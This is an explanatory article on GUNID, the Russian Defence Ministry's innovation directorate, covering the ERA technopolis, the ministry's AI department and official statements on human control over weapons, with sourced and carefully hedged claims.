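# GUNID: the Russian Defence Ministry's directorate for military innovation and AI

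## What is GUNID, and where does it sit in the Russian Defence Ministry?

GUNID is a main directorate of the Russian Ministry of Defence that looks for new technologies and helps bring them into the armed forces. The acronym is from the Russian for "Main Directorate of Research Activity" (*Glavnoe upravlenie nauchno-issledovatel'skoi deyatel'nosti*), the opening words of a much longer official title. The directorate dates from February 2013, and by August 2022 it had a second name, the Main Directorate of Innovative Development, or GUIR. Both names appear in writing on Russian military AI because the directorate coordinates the institutes, universities and companies that do research for the ministry, and supervises ERA, the ministry's research campus on the Black Sea. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a survey of Russian defence AI, describes it as the coordinator of Russia's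 whole defence innovation infrastructure.

### Origins, 2010–2013

In September 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev told a meeting on the arms industry that Russia needed an organisation to explore and commission risky, breakthrough defence technologies. He gave DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, as an example. The state set up the Advanced Research Foundation (FPI) in October 2012, and *Defense Innovation in Russia* (Adamsky, 2014) traces it back to that meeting.

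The Defence Ministry created its own Defense Solutions Bureau in 2010. Sergei Shoigu became defence minister in November 2012, and by the end of the year he had authorised a larger system of advanced military research built on the bureau. General Yevgeny Cherdakov, then head of the ministry's analytical and information centre, presented the system to journalists in April 2013. According to The Moscow Times' *Defense Ministry Creates New Research System* (2013), it included units of the ministry's Moscow headquarters, a robotics research institute, elements of the different branches of the armed forces, and regional centres in St Petersburg, Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and other military and industrial cities. It was meant to search the whole country for technologies that the military could use. As evidence that the approach worked, The Moscow Times reported, Cherdakov said that eight of the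 old bureau's projects had become firm orders in 2012, which is a modest number and comes from an official with an interest in the result.

The robotics institute, whose full name is the Main Research and Testing Center of Robotics, has the clearest documentary record. Army Guide's *Main Research and Testing Center of Robotics of the MoD RF* dates it to a decision by the minister on 27 November 2012, the month Shoigu took office. The institute started work on 1 June 2013.

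The directorate was founded in February 2013, between those two dates. It was most likely one of the "headquarters units" Cherdakov described, though he did not single it out. Adamsky's account supports this. He writes that when the authorities chose a director for the FPI, they also announced a similar body inside the Defence Ministry, a "department of the breakthrough technologies" under Deputy Minister Oleg Ostapenko. Ostapenko was already responsible for all of the ministry's science and technology work, including a department of innovations and another that analysed advanced foreign technology. Vladimir Putin appointed the FPI's director, the retired general Andrei Grigoryev, at the very end of January or the very start of February 2013, according to The Moscow Times' *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed* (2013). The announcement Adamsky describes and the directorate's founding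 were therefore probably only weeks apart. Adamsky does not name the directorate, so the match rests on the timing and the similarity of the tasks.

### The order of the names

The full form of the older name, in Zysk's translation, is Main Directorate of Research and Technological Support of Advanced Technologies (Innovative Research). She lists it as the former name and GUIR as the current one, which matches the dated documents. In a notice of 12 February 2021, which she cites, the ministry used the older name when congratulating the directorate on its eighth anniversary. On 19 August 2022, during the ministry's annual Army forum near Moscow, Aviation & Defence Universe (2022) identified Major General Alexander Osadchuk as head of the Main Directorate for Innovative Development. The name therefore changed within those eighteen months, though Zysk cites no order for the change.

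The ministry may have gone back to the older name after 2023. In a notice of 26 July 2024, the Russian Defence Ministry (2024) described Colonel Yury Veselov as deputy head of the "Main Directorate of Scientific Studies and Engineering Support of Advanced Technologies". This is plainly another English translation of the long GUNID title, not the GUIR one. But the ministry's translators may simply have worked from an old template. Without an order or a new statute, it is safer to treat this single press notice as a hint than as proof of a second renaming.

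The confusion also appears in specialist literature. In its study of the Russian arms industry, the London think tank Chatham House (2025) uses the newer name for the main body that coordinates and supervises military research, and a few paragraphs later uses the older name for the body that supervises ERA. It does not say that the two are the same organisation, so a reader could easily count them as two. The short form also appears on the English website of a Russian research institute, the Federal Research Centre for Projects Evaluation and Consulting Services, which lists "GUNID of Russian Defense Ministry" alongside the Russian Venture Company and the Industrial Development Fund.

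### Tasks and the cooperation network

According to Zysk, the directorate organises innovation in the ministry and supports scientific and technical programmes that create favourable conditions for it. It also monitors new technologies in Russia and abroad, especially those that could threaten national security. Her source for the monitoring role is an extract from the directorate's statute, which has the older name in its title. This role makes the directorate partly a warning service, which is supposed to notice if a foreign laboratory or army develops something that could put Russian forces at a disadvantage.

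Most descriptions of the directorate, however, concentrate on its network of outside partners. Zysk reports that by 2020 this network had more than 1,200 members, including industrial parks, engineering centres, technology platforms, universities, research institutes and financial development institutions. She notes elsewhere that they came from 25 Russian regions. The 2020 figure comes from an article by a Russian major general, Andrei Goncharov, in the journal *Natsional'naya oborona* (National Defence), so it is the military's count of its own contacts. It counts a development bank the same as a laboratory, and it does not show how many members held a contract, received money or delivered anything a soldier could use.

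The number for AI alone is much smaller. Zvezda, a media group that the ministry runs, reported in 2022 that more than 150 enterprises, research organisations and educational institutions were taking part in joint military and civilian work on AI for weapons and combat operations, a figure Zysk also cites. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a partner, so they do not show that an eighth of the directorate's network works on AI.

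Research by Chatham House gives reason to be careful with both. Chatham House finds that the arms industry rarely deals with the civilian world, because the state classifies too much and the two sides do not trust each other. It also argues that heavy centralisation further limits collaboration. A ministry can list 1,200 partners and actually work with few of them. The research does not cover the directorate's own network, so it raises doubt about what the figure means but does not refute it.

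### What coordination involves

The ministry's July 2024 notice is a rare account of the directorate's staff at work. Veselov chaired a session of a ministry board on innovations and technologies at the Patriot congress centre. The participants discussed suggestions from military command bodies and reviewed projects from Russian organisations that wanted to work for the armed forces. They assessed the work of the board's expert groups, heard reports on how units had received new domestic equipment, and looked at new models from companies, research centres and universities. The stated aim was to steer companies' own development work towards what the forces in Ukraine needed.

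Coordination here means bringing together people who have a problem and people who may have a device, and having experts judge the match. The directorate played a similar role at the 2022 Army forum. Aviation & Defence Universe reported that GUNID organised a conference there on new ways for the military to work with universities, and that the Ministry of Science and Higher Education took part.

It is less clear who is responsible for a project after it is approved. Chatham House says a separate Commission for Innovative Projects and Technologies supervises implementation. Veselov probably chaired this commission in 2024, since the ministry called the body he chaired both a "board" and a "commission" in its notice. If so, the directorate and the commission are formally separate but share senior staff, and the directorate has more say over implementation than the formal division implies.

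Most of the research happens outside the directorate. According to Europe Diplomatic Magazine's summary of his work, Johan Engvall of the Swedish Defence Research Agency divides Russian military research among several types of organisation. Research institutes do applied military research, and design bureaus turn the results into prototypes that can go into production. Chatham House adds the scientific-production associations, which are also inherited from the Soviet system. The directorate is a ministry office that deals with all these types of organisation.

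The ministry's robotics centre came out of the same reorganisation as the directorate, but Army Guide describes it as a research organisation that carries out applied studies and tests of military robots, and as the ministry's lead institution in that field. Zysk places the 46th Central Research Institute in the same group, among the ministry's scientific testing centres for AI, autonomy and robotics. When a Russian robot or recognition system appears in the news, the technical work is more likely to have come from one of these centres or a company than from the directorate, even if the directorate helped bring the parties together.

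### The directorate and the FPI

The FPI is easy to confuse with the directorate because the two bodies are almost the same age and officials have described both in terms of breakthrough technology. One difference is that the directorate is part of the Defence Ministry and works for the minister, while the FPI is outside the ministry. In 2013 Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister for the defence industry, chaired both the FPI and the government's Military-Industrial Commission.

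They also do different things. The FPI runs a portfolio of its own projects. Adamsky records Grigoryev as saying that it would look 15 to 20 years ahead and build only demonstration prototypes. Zysk lists the Marker unmanned ground vehicle, a deep-diving autonomous submersible and work on superconductors among its later programmes. The FPI has its own budget, though a smaller one than people first expected. Early Russian reports gave figures of 3 to 12 billion a year but differed on whether the unit was dollars or roubles. Chatham House puts the initial annual budget at only about $70 million for 40 to 50 projects, which is much closer to the rouble reading.

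Cherdakov said in 2013 that the ministry's new system would not duplicate the FPI because it would concentrate on military technology. The FPI also worked primarily on defence, however, so the distinction was thin. Adamsky thought the division of labour unclear and expected the FPI and its counterpart in the ministry to overlap substantially. He also reported that some Russian commentators worried that the FPI, unlike DARPA, would lack administrative power because it stood outside the defence ministry. On that argument, the directorate had an advantage over the better-known foundation because it belonged to the organisation that would use the technology and could put a question to a military command without going through another part of the government.

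Adamsky concluded that no single body, including the directorate, led Russian military innovation. The ministry also had a Council on Scientific and Technical Policy, chaired by the minister with the chief of the General Staff as his deputy. The council drafted decisions on research and controlled five military research institutes, which the ministry had formed from 19 military science committees and 38 research organisations. Chatham House later described the directorate as the main coordinating and supervising body, which suggests that its standing had grown by 2025. Even so, it has to work with bodies that have their own budgets, laboratories and patrons. In 2021 the ministry decided to create another, a separate department for AI.

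### Leadership and chain of command

Osadchuk is the only head of the directorate named in the works cited here. He held the post by August 2022, with the rank of major general. He also represented the Army forum to the press, giving its daily attendance figures. The coverage does not describe his earlier career.

Goncharov is a plausible earlier head of the directorate. He was a major general, and his 2020 article, which supplied the figure of 1,200 partners, was about how the ministry organises innovation. But Zysk's bibliography lists his rank and not his post, so it is a guess that he led the directorate. Cherdakov is a weaker candidate for first head, because The Moscow Times reported that he held a different job at the time. Ostapenko oversaw the field as a deputy minister, one level above the directorate's head. Veselov was deputy head in July 2024. None of these sources names the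 directorate's first head or the person who leads it in 2026.

Its place in the chain of command has also become less clear. In August 2026 the ministry redistributed duties among its deputy ministers and made Aleksei Krivoruchko responsible for developing advanced weapons and equipment, according to RT's *Замглавы МО Криворучко будет отвечать за развитие перспективного вооружения* (2026). Colonel General Aleksandr Sanchik took over weapons ordering and technical support for the troops. On 6 November Putin signed a decree that gave the chief of armaments the rank of deputy minister, according to Kondratyeva's *Две новые должности появились в структуре Минобороны РФ* (2026). Krivoruchko is the directorate's most likely superior because his new duties are closest to its work, but the RT report does not mention the directorate.

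## What is the ERA technopolis, and what does it do?

ERA is the ministry's campus in Anapa, a resort town on the Black Sea. The ministry calls it a technopolis, and it has laboratories, workshops and housing on one site. Under the ministry's plan, civilian scientists work there alongside young graduates doing their compulsory military service. The directorate coordinates the research but shares control of the campus with more powerful people and organisations.

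### Why the ministry built it, and why in Anapa

Putin told the ministry to study the idea in September 2017. Shoigu approved a concept on 18 December and showed Putin a model of the campus on 22 February 2018. A week later Putin warned parliament that a technological gap could push Russia to the margins of world development, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018). On 25 June he signed Decree No. 364, which set out ERA's goals. By then builders were at work on the 17-hectare site, a former ministry resort, as Nikolsky reported in *Lofty Goals* (2018). The ministry planned to open the campus that September and finish construction in 2020.

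OE Watch's *A Militarized Silicon Valley in Russia* calls technological backwardness a recurrent theme of Russian history, and reports that Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov wanted ERA to find and develop breakthrough defence technology. Bendett (2018), in *Russia Wants to Build a Whole City for Developing Weapons*, recalls that the Soviet Union had responded to the same fear of falling behind by putting its universities and scientific institutes to work for the armed forces. Colonel Fyodor Dedus, ERA's chief in 2018, said that the campus would cut the time needed to design and test a new weapon from ten years to three.

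The ministry chose Anapa at least partly for its climate. Its plans included about 1,400 flats, a swimming pool, a sports complex, and 18 laboratories with 800 pieces of equipment. Eurasia Daily Monitor, otherwise scathing about the project, expected many scientists to want to work there.

### Who runs ERA

ERA is legally separate from the directorate. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctioned people and organisations, lists it as a federal state autonomous institution, a type of state body that can earn its own money as well as receive public funds. Its registration number begins with the codes for 2003 and for Primorsky Krai, on Russia's Pacific coast, so the ministry probably converted an older institution from that region instead of registering a new one.

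In a 2021 chapter for Chatham House, Zysk described how ERA was run. A council chaired by Yury Borisov, a deputy prime minister and former deputy defence minister, managed ERA as a whole. Its members came from the ministry, national and local government, state corporations, research organisations and the FPI. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, a large state research centre best known for nuclear physics, had overall charge of the research. Specialised military bodies provided scientific leadership, and the directorate coordinated the research and development.

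The same chapter confirms that Major General Goncharov headed the directorate at the time. But Borisov and Kovalchuk both had more political influence than a major general. According to Nikolsky, Kovalchuk had been close to Putin since the 1990s. As a result, ERA probably had better access to the Kremlin than an ordinary military institute, and the directorate was only partly responsible for what happened at ERA.

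### Research companies

Since 2013 the ministry has run research companies (*nauchnye roty*), military units in which conscripts with scientific or technical training spend their year of service in a laboratory. It moved some of these companies to ERA. The 2018 plan, made before the campus opened, was for about 2,000 scientists on the site, including about 200 servicemen in four companies. By March 2021 eight companies were working there, according to Chatham House. If these were the size originally planned, ERA had about 400 researchers in uniform.

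The companies also did work for particular parts of the armed forces, including the Aerospace Forces, the directorate that looks after nuclear weapons, the military topographers, the weather service and GUNID.

A recruiting leaflet from ERA (abbreviated ВИТ «ЭРА» in Russian), which a university website carried in March 2023, pairs the eighth company with a testing laboratory for computing, whose work included developing Russian-made hardware and software. The leaflet also advertises housing by the sea, an ice rink and open-air pools.

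The companies give the ministry educated labour and a way to recruit. Many of the servicemen continue their research at ministry institutes after their service, some at ERA, and Chatham House thinks this may ease the arms industry's shortage of specialists. But conscripts serve for one year, which is a short time in weapons research. Even on Dedus's three-year schedule, a project would pass through three intakes of conscripts, so its continuity would depend on the civilian staff and the conscripts who stayed.

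### From laboratory to prototype

ERA has three clusters. The research cluster runs laboratory experiments and computer simulations. The education cluster teaches soldiers, cadets and students who take military subjects at civilian universities. The production cluster builds prototypes.

Outside organisations take part through cooperation agreements. Innopolis University, an IT university in Tatarstan, signed one at the Army forum on 24 August 2018. It covered joint research, experiments and the exchange of technical information, according to digital.tatarstan.ru's *The University of Innopolis signs an agreement with Military innovative Technopolis ERA* (2018). By 2021 more than 100 defence companies were due to contribute to what ERA called its "bank of ideas". The partners included the arms maker Kalashnikov, the aircraft maker Sukhoi and Sozvezdie, which makes electronic warfare systems.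 Others, such as the solar panel manufacturer Hevel and the cybersecurity firm Rostelecom-Solar, had large civilian businesses. As with the directorate's own network, being listed as a partner does not show that a company worked in Anapa.

The Kulibin Research and Production Center is ERA's small factory. After a team at ERA or at a partner produces a design sample, Kulibin makes prototypes or a small batch on an accelerated schedule. According to Zysk, it can work metal, process carbon materials and 3D-print in plastic, photopolymer, metal and ceramics. It also develops and tests batteries and small spacecraft. With a workshop on site, researchers do not have to persuade a large arms plant to interrupt production for a few trial parts. Kulibin cannot produce enough to equip an army, so the forces still depend on ordinary factories for anything they need in quantity. In 2018 Major General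 Roman Kordyukov, then acting head of the directorate, said that ERA would pass its breakthroughs to Russian industry.

The production side also includes the Lomonosov Microelectronics Design Center. A design centre can reduce Russia's reliance on foreign chip designs, but someone still has to manufacture the chips. Zysk lists microelectronics among the foreign components Russia depends on and says sanctions have made the problem worse.

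### Research fields and the AI laboratory

ERA began with four fields, which Kordyukov listed in July 2018: information technology and automated control, information security, robotics, and energy and life-support equipment. By 2021 Chatham House counted 14. The new ones included AI, machine vision, small spacecraft, biotechnology, nanomaterials, weather support, underwater sound detection, and weapons "based on new physical principles", a Russian category that covers directed-energy, electromagnetic, radiological and genetic weapons. Zysk's 2023 list adds radar and targeting for high-precision weapons. The number of research companies only doubled between 2018 and 2021, so ERA had fewer companies than fields.

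The AI laboratory opened in September 2019, after a 2018 ministry conference recommended one for testing promising software and hardware. Andrei Morozov, ERA's deputy head for scientific and educational activities, says that almost all of the campus's research involves AI, and that AI is more a means than an end. That description is reasonable, since a machine-vision system may use AI to recognise a vehicle, and a drone may use it to steer when it loses contact with its operator. But ERA's AI effort is very hard to measure, because a project in almost any field can count towards it. The laboratory's existence does not show how much of ERA's staff or money goes to AI.

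### Looking for a finished project

Published accounts of ERA do not follow any project all the way from an idea to equipment in service. For example, Chatham House lists autonomous drone control among the more prominent ERA research results that the ministry assessed in 2019, along with machine vision, telemedicine, neural networks and AI for medical diagnosis. The account does not name a drone, give a test result or mention an order from the forces. ERA's AI laboratory opened only in September of that year, so it probably contributed little to those results.

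One experiment from 2020 is described more clearly, but it was GUNID's and may not have involved ERA. GUNID looked at whether it could quickly build a deployable underwater "lighting" system (probably a literal translation of a Russian term for surveillance) for use against small underwater drones and saboteurs. The experiment used underwater and aerial drones and sonar stations to relay information and control signals. Chatham House does not report whether the navy adopted the system.

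The Defence Ministry's Commission for Innovative Projects and Technologies assessed 120 projects in 2019 and approved 42 for implementation, according to official sources. These figures cover the whole ministry and do not show how many projects came from ERA or how many of the 42 reached the troops.

There is good evidence that the ministry built a working campus with laboratories, a prototype factory and a supply of young researchers, but very little evidence that the campus has changed what Russian soldiers use. Secrecy could explain some of this lack of evidence, but probably not all of it, because the ministry likes to show off new equipment and holds a large annual exhibition partly for that purpose.

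### Arguments over the model

Eurasia Daily Monitor argued in 2018 that ERA would fail because of the way the ministry had set it up. Officials would decide in advance what results they wanted, which would narrow the research. The ministry would own the patents, so inventors would have no profit motive, and a promising discovery could go undeveloped if state money ran out. The article compared ERA to a comfortable version of Stalin's *sharashkas*, the prison laboratories where convicted scientists worked for the state.

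Kordyukov presented the lack of a commercial purpose as a strength, saying that each ERA project already had a customer and a user. Having a customer from the start helps prevent developers from building systems the military can't use. Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, a former head of the directorate, complained in 2014 that Russian industry had built many robotic systems without asking the armed services what they needed, and that most were useless to them. But this approach works less well for research whose use nobody can yet foresee, which is the kind a centre for breakthrough technology is supposed to do.

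The *sharashka* comparison is weaker than the rest of the critique, because prisoners in those laboratories worked under threat of a labour camp, while ERA attracts graduates by offering sea views and swimming pools. The point about ownership is more serious. Morozov partly answers it by saying that military technology is often dual-use and can benefit civilian industry, but he does not explain how an inventor would share in that benefit.

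Sources also disagree about how much funding matters. Eurasia Daily Monitor stressed that the US military budget was more than ten times Russia's, and reported that the cost of building ERA was unknown. But Chatham House cites Leonid Gokhberg, an economist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, who blames Russia's stagnant innovation more on inefficient use of funds than on a shortage of them. If he is right, a bigger budget for ERA would not have solved the main problem. Chatham House also questions whether the government learned anything from Skolkovo, the civilian "Russian Silicon Valley" of 2009, whose results it calls less than impressive.

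Bendett wrote in 2018 that, to succeed, ERA would have to add to Russia's existing research and give young scientists enough support to produce real results. He thought the state might copy it elsewhere if it succeeded, but that it could otherwise become another project that failed because of heavy-handed innovation policy. Judging by the public evidence, ERA has done better at gathering young scientists than at showing results.

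### Sanctions, strikes and present status

The United States imposed sanctions on ERA on 15 April 2021, ten months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sanctions block any property ERA has in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with ERA. US export restrictions followed on 19 July, according to BlackSeaNews' *Federal State Autonomous Institution Military Innovative Technopolis Era*.

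The U.S. Department of the Treasury explained its sanctions on ERA in *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021), stating that ERA houses and supports units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, that are responsible for offensive cyber and information operations. Russian descriptions of ERA leave this out. The announcement does not identify the units or give evidence. The claim is consistent with ERA's work on information security, but a campus with no GRU presence would also do such work. If the Treasury is right, part of ERA's value to the ministry comes from supporting these operations, which a list of prototypes would not show.

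The war has since reached Anapa. Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said an overnight attack on 9 September 2026 destroyed a fighter jet, a helicopter and two radar systems there, according to hromadske's *Ukraine says drones destroyed Russian Su-33 fighter, Mi-8 helicopter in Anapa*. A drone attack the same month damaged three houses and a kindergarten in the town, according to Caucasian Knot's *The kindergarten in Anapa is closed for repairs after a drone attack*. Militarnyi's *Drones Attack Temryuk Port, From Which Russia Ships Cargo to Occupied Crimea* (2026) reports explosions near the port of Temryuk, in the same region, on the night of 4 December and attributes them to a likely drone attack. These reports are not evidence of a hit on ERA, but they do mean its laboratories are within range of Ukrainian drones, a risk that mattered much less when the ministry picked the site in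 2017.

It is uncertain how much work continues at ERA. The latest detailed evidence of activity on the campus comes from Zysk's study and the recruiting leaflet, both from 2023. Borisov, one of ERA's patrons, left the government in 2022, and Shoigu, another, left the Defence Ministry in 2024. Their departures do not show that the ministry has closed or reorganised ERA, but the council that Zysk described in 2021 may no longer run it in the same form.

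## What part does the directorate play in the ministry's AI work?

The AI laboratory at ERA grew out of a conference in March 2018, when the Defence Ministry tried to bring Russian AI research together for military use. That year the directorate took on its own AI task, judging a design competition. In 2021 the ministry decided to set up a specialist AI department, which later assessed AI projects itself. The directorate therefore does less of the ministry's AI work than its role as general coordinator suggests, although its head made some of the main announcements.

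### The 2018 conference and competition

The ministry held the conference with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at only about 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million. Bendett (2018), in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*, thought the ministry's leaders hoped to compete through better organisation because they could not outspend their competitors.

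Officials published ten recommendations afterwards. Four would have created a consortium on AI and big data, a fund for analytical algorithms, the laboratory at ERA, and a National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Four more covered specialist training, monitoring of AI research in Russia and abroad, a system for checking that AI products meet requirements, and war games on how AI would change military operations. The last two were to discuss the proposals at that August's Army forum and to hold an annual AI conference.

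The organisers named the bodies responsible for most of these tasks, and the directorate was not among them. The FPI was to plan the national centre with the Academy and lead the work on the checking system. It had also just proposed that the ministry standardise its AI work along four lines: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous systems, and support for weapons over their life cycle.

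The recommendations were not binding, and Bendett (2019), in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy*, describes them as guiding principles rather than an official document. Zysk writes that several were later realised, including the ERA laboratory. A National Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence followed in September 2022, but it is attached to the government as a whole and helps to carry out the national AI strategy, which the state-owned bank Sberbank had played a key part in drafting. In 2018 Bendett had expected to compare the centre with the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, but it is much more civilian than the Pentagon's centre.

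The ministry also kept up the discussions. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), a newsletter from an American research organisation, covers an AI conference at the 2020 forum. Interfax's *Army 2021 forum's business program focused on AI systems* (2021) reports that a deputy chief of the General Staff called AI a key item in that year's business programme. It is less clear whether the consortium proposed in 2018 was formed. Sberbank and other large companies formed an "AI Russia Alliance" in November 2019, but that was a business group, and the 2018 proposal had come from Moscow State University and a research centre of the Academy.

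In a separate announcement early in 2018, the ministry invited "designers of robotics technologies" to compete in developing AI, and the directorate was to choose the winning designs. Bendett reports that the directorate would pay special attention to big data, machine vision and machine learning. He was writing in April, before there were any results, so he could not report whether a winning design reached the troops.

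### Why the ministry wanted a customer for AI

Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, announced the AI department at a conference in Sevastopol on 31 May 2021. The state news agency TASS reported that it would have its own budget, that the ministry should finish setting it up by 1 December, and that "a customer for artificial intelligence" would start work the following year.

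In Russian arms procurement, a customer is the body that orders a product, pays for it and accepts the result. AI fits badly into that system because it is usually a component of a larger product. A missile programme may pay for AI in its guidance system and a drone programme may pay for image recognition, but neither has much reason to fund a method that both could use, so a laboratory with such a method may have no buyer. Osyko did not give this reasoning, but he said that practical application was "missing today" and that the ministry could drive it. Zysk likewise says the department exists because the ministry was judged to be doing too little to put AI into practice.

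Osadchuk presented the department at the Army forum on 17 August 2022. According to Buchaniec (2022) in the trade publication C4ISRNET, he said the ministry had created it to intensify the use of AI in developing weapons and military equipment. Zysk dates its creation to 2021, so the ministry may have met its deadline and waited more than eight months to publicise it. Osyko gave no figure for the budget.

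Buchaniec suggests that the department could serve as a counter to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had opened that February. The American office's job is to spread AI throughout the US armed forces. Osadchuk described a narrower role for the Russian department, concerned with weapons and equipment.

### Inside the directorate or beside it?

English-language reports call the new body both a "department" and a "directorate". In Russian it is an *upravlenie*, while Osadchuk's organisation is a *glavnoe upravlenie*, or main directorate. A main directorate can contain ordinary ones, so the names alone do not show whether Osadchuk was in charge of the new body.

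Two facts suggest that he was, though neither is strong evidence. Osadchuk made the announcement, but he was speaking for the whole forum that week. He was also a major general, while the Russian Ministry of Defence's *Russian Defence Ministry works on counteracting intellectual systems of AFU uncrewed surface* (2024) calls the department's head, Vasily Elistratov, a colonel. But a colonel could also run a small department that reports to someone else.

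There is better evidence that the department is separate from the directorate. Osyko promised the department separate funding and compared its tasks with those of another ministry body, the Department for Advanced Inter-Discipline Research. TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022) places it "within the ministry" and does not mention a parent directorate. The ministry's release also gives Elistratov's title without naming one. The two are most likely separate and cooperate closely, although only a statute or an organisation chart could prove it. If so, the directorate coordinates military research in general but does not control the money the ministry set aside for AI.

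### From database to trials

Elistratov's plan, as Zysk describes it, starts with a database of relevant AI technologies. Experts assess the entries and recommend some for the defence sector to work on. Projects that pass then go to ERA for trials.

The expert assessment is the best-documented step, because the department held one at the 2022 Army forum. A newspaper published the plan on the forum's opening day, and a participating Russian research institute, Институт развития информационного общества, reprinted it in *Yuri Hohlov took part in the examination of innovative projects using AI* (2022). The assessment was due to run from 15 to 18 August. Developers would present their work in panel discussions and poster sessions so that experts could compare projects at different stages of readiness. Some would take part remotely, from places including St Petersburg, Karachay-Cherkessia in the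 North Caucasus, and Sarov, the closed town where Russia designs nuclear warheads.

The department invited government bodies, state corporations, the FPI, the Academy of Sciences, universities and defence research organisations. The experts had to decide whether the best work was suitable for a register of technologies recommended for military and dual-use AI. The purpose was to put the ministry in touch with possible contractors earlier and shorten the time between research and use. Yuri Hohlov, who chairs the institute's board, took part on the first three days, which confirms that the assessment went ahead.

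It is less certain that the department used the trials at ERA. Zysk's source for them is a news report from August 2020, nine months before Osyko announced the department. The ministry may have planned the trials first and handed them to the department later, but the report is too early to confirm that the department used them. If it did, its projects would have come back to the directorate at the trial stage.

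A place on the register was also only a recommendation. The published plan does not guarantee contracts for listed projects, and the institute does not report how many projects the experts accepted. The department could become the customer Osyko wanted only if it also placed orders, and there is much less public information about its orders than about its exhibitions.

### What officials announced at the Army forum

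The 2022 forum had more than 1,500 exhibitors and over 20,000 weapons and systems, according to Bendett and Edmonds's *ARMY-2022 Recap* (2022). It opened with a congress on "strategic leadership" and AI. *Congress Strategic Leadership and Artificial Intelligence Technologies starts at ARMY 2022* (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2022) says that because of sanctions, Russia could introduce AI widely only by moving to domestic software and hardware. That is hard to do. Zysk notes that Nvidia, whose processors run a great deal of AI, had suspended sales to Russia.

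Elistratov told TASS at the forum that AI was already present in all weapons, especially high-precision ones. This definition is so broad that it probably includes guidance software much older than the department. He called the war of the future "a war of machines" but said the ministry was, for now, still paying a lot of attention to training soldiers. TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022) also quotes him as saying that troops in Ukraine were sending back the information his department needed to make weapons "more efficient and smarter".

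By August 2024 AI had moved up the ministry's agenda. Andrei Belousov, who had replaced Shoigu as minister that May, named a management system that uses AI among four conditions for success in modern war, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Minister Says Robots, AI Key to Defeating West* (2024). Officials also presented a ten-year defence plan with a separate section on AI. Defense News (2024) reported that they had not yet said how much money it would receive. A separate section makes it harder for other programmes to absorb the funds, but Russian AI plans have been cut before. According to Zysk, funding in the civilian roadmap fell from 56.8 billion roubles over four years in the 2019 version to about 24.6 billion over seven in the December 2022 version.

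Elistratov's most concrete announcement in 2024 was that armoured vehicles damaged in Ukraine were coming back from repair with "AI elements". www1.ru's *Russia ahead of the West in introducing AI into military equipment* (2024) lists these as remotely controlled weapon modules, automatic target tracking and systems that support movement. Some of this may involve little AI. A person can operate a remotely controlled gun with a camera and a joystick, though automatic tracking needs software that recognises and follows a moving object. Elistratov said the modernised vehicles performed much better than the basic models but gave no test results.

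He also said that his department was working on ways to stop Ukraine's naval drones. The ministry quoted him as saying that the best car thief is someone who installs alarms, meaning that people who build intelligent robots are well placed to defeat them.

Elistratov's claim that Russia was ahead attracted the most attention abroad. In Fox News' *Expert dismisses Russian commander’s ‘highly unlikely’ claim about crucial military advantage* (2024), he appears to make it without qualification, saying that Russia was "ahead of our foreign partners". Russian coverage was more modest. A www1.ru report of 13 August quotes him as saying that Russian technology was ahead "in some aspects", and says he admitted that the industry was in a difficult state and that fitting software to real hardware took extra work.

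Rebekah Koffler, a former officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Fox News it was "highly unlikely" that Russia was ahead of the United States. She thought Russia was probably close to China and ahead of Iran and North Korea. Fox News compared about $54 million for AI in Russia's 2024 federal budget with $1.8 billion in the US defence budgets for 2024 and 2025. The figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

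Koffler is probably right about AI as a whole, since Russia admitted in its own 2019 national strategy that it lagged behind the United States and China. Elistratov's narrower claim could still be true of some battlefield equipment, because few armies have had as many recent chances to test theirs in combat. But he did not say which areas he meant, so nobody can check the claim.

The department also has trouble recruiting. Defense News reported that the ministry was unlikely to develop AI weapons effectively by itself, because the best graduates tend not to join its research institutes. Pavel Luzin of the Center for European Policy Analysis told the newspaper that the government was relying on state companies and the Era Foundation instead. That August the foundation chose eight projects, including an unmanned boat and a drone detector, for mass-production funding. Choosing projects to fund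 is closer to a customer's role than keeping a register of recommended technologies is.

At a ministry board meeting in December 2025, Belousov was still asking for "particular attention" to AI, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025).

### Who decides to fire

Osadchuk made his best-known statement on AI in an interview with Zvezda television on 18 August 2023, during that year's Army forum. He said AI would never have the right to use weapons, because that decision would always belong to humans. TASS quoted him as saying that the military could "never be able to trust this to artificial intelligence". He approved of using AI to identify objects and advise on decisions, and praised its results in navigation and in recognising text, speech and images.

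Russian diplomats have taken a less definite position. Zysk reports that Russia officially considers the loss of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons inadmissible, but argues that states could not agree on what "meaningful" requires without politicising the question. As of her 2023 study, Russia had consistently opposed any binding treaty to ban such weapons, partly, she writes, because restrictions could slow its AI development. In July 2022 Russia's mission to the UN in Geneva argued that autonomous weapons do not panic or take revenge, and that their greater accuracy could spare civilians. Zysk finds the argument about civilians hollow in view of Russia's attacks on them in Ukraine.

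In the same month, the government adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. The text appears to be secret, and Zysk's source for the concept is a speech that a Russian diplomat gave at the UN that October. The concept may require a human decision before every attack or allow exceptions. Russia's public 2021 code of ethics for AI does not settle this, because it applies only to civilian systems.

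Osadchuk's statement is compatible with Russia's opposition to a treaty, because a government can intend to keep humans in charge and still refuse to let other states hold it to that promise. The concept is secret, so it is impossible to tell whether the statement agrees with it. The statement goes further than the diplomatic position, since "never" allows no exception for the advantages that the mission in Geneva described. However, Osadchuk, who heads a research directorate and does not write the rules for firing weapons, made the remark in a television interview.

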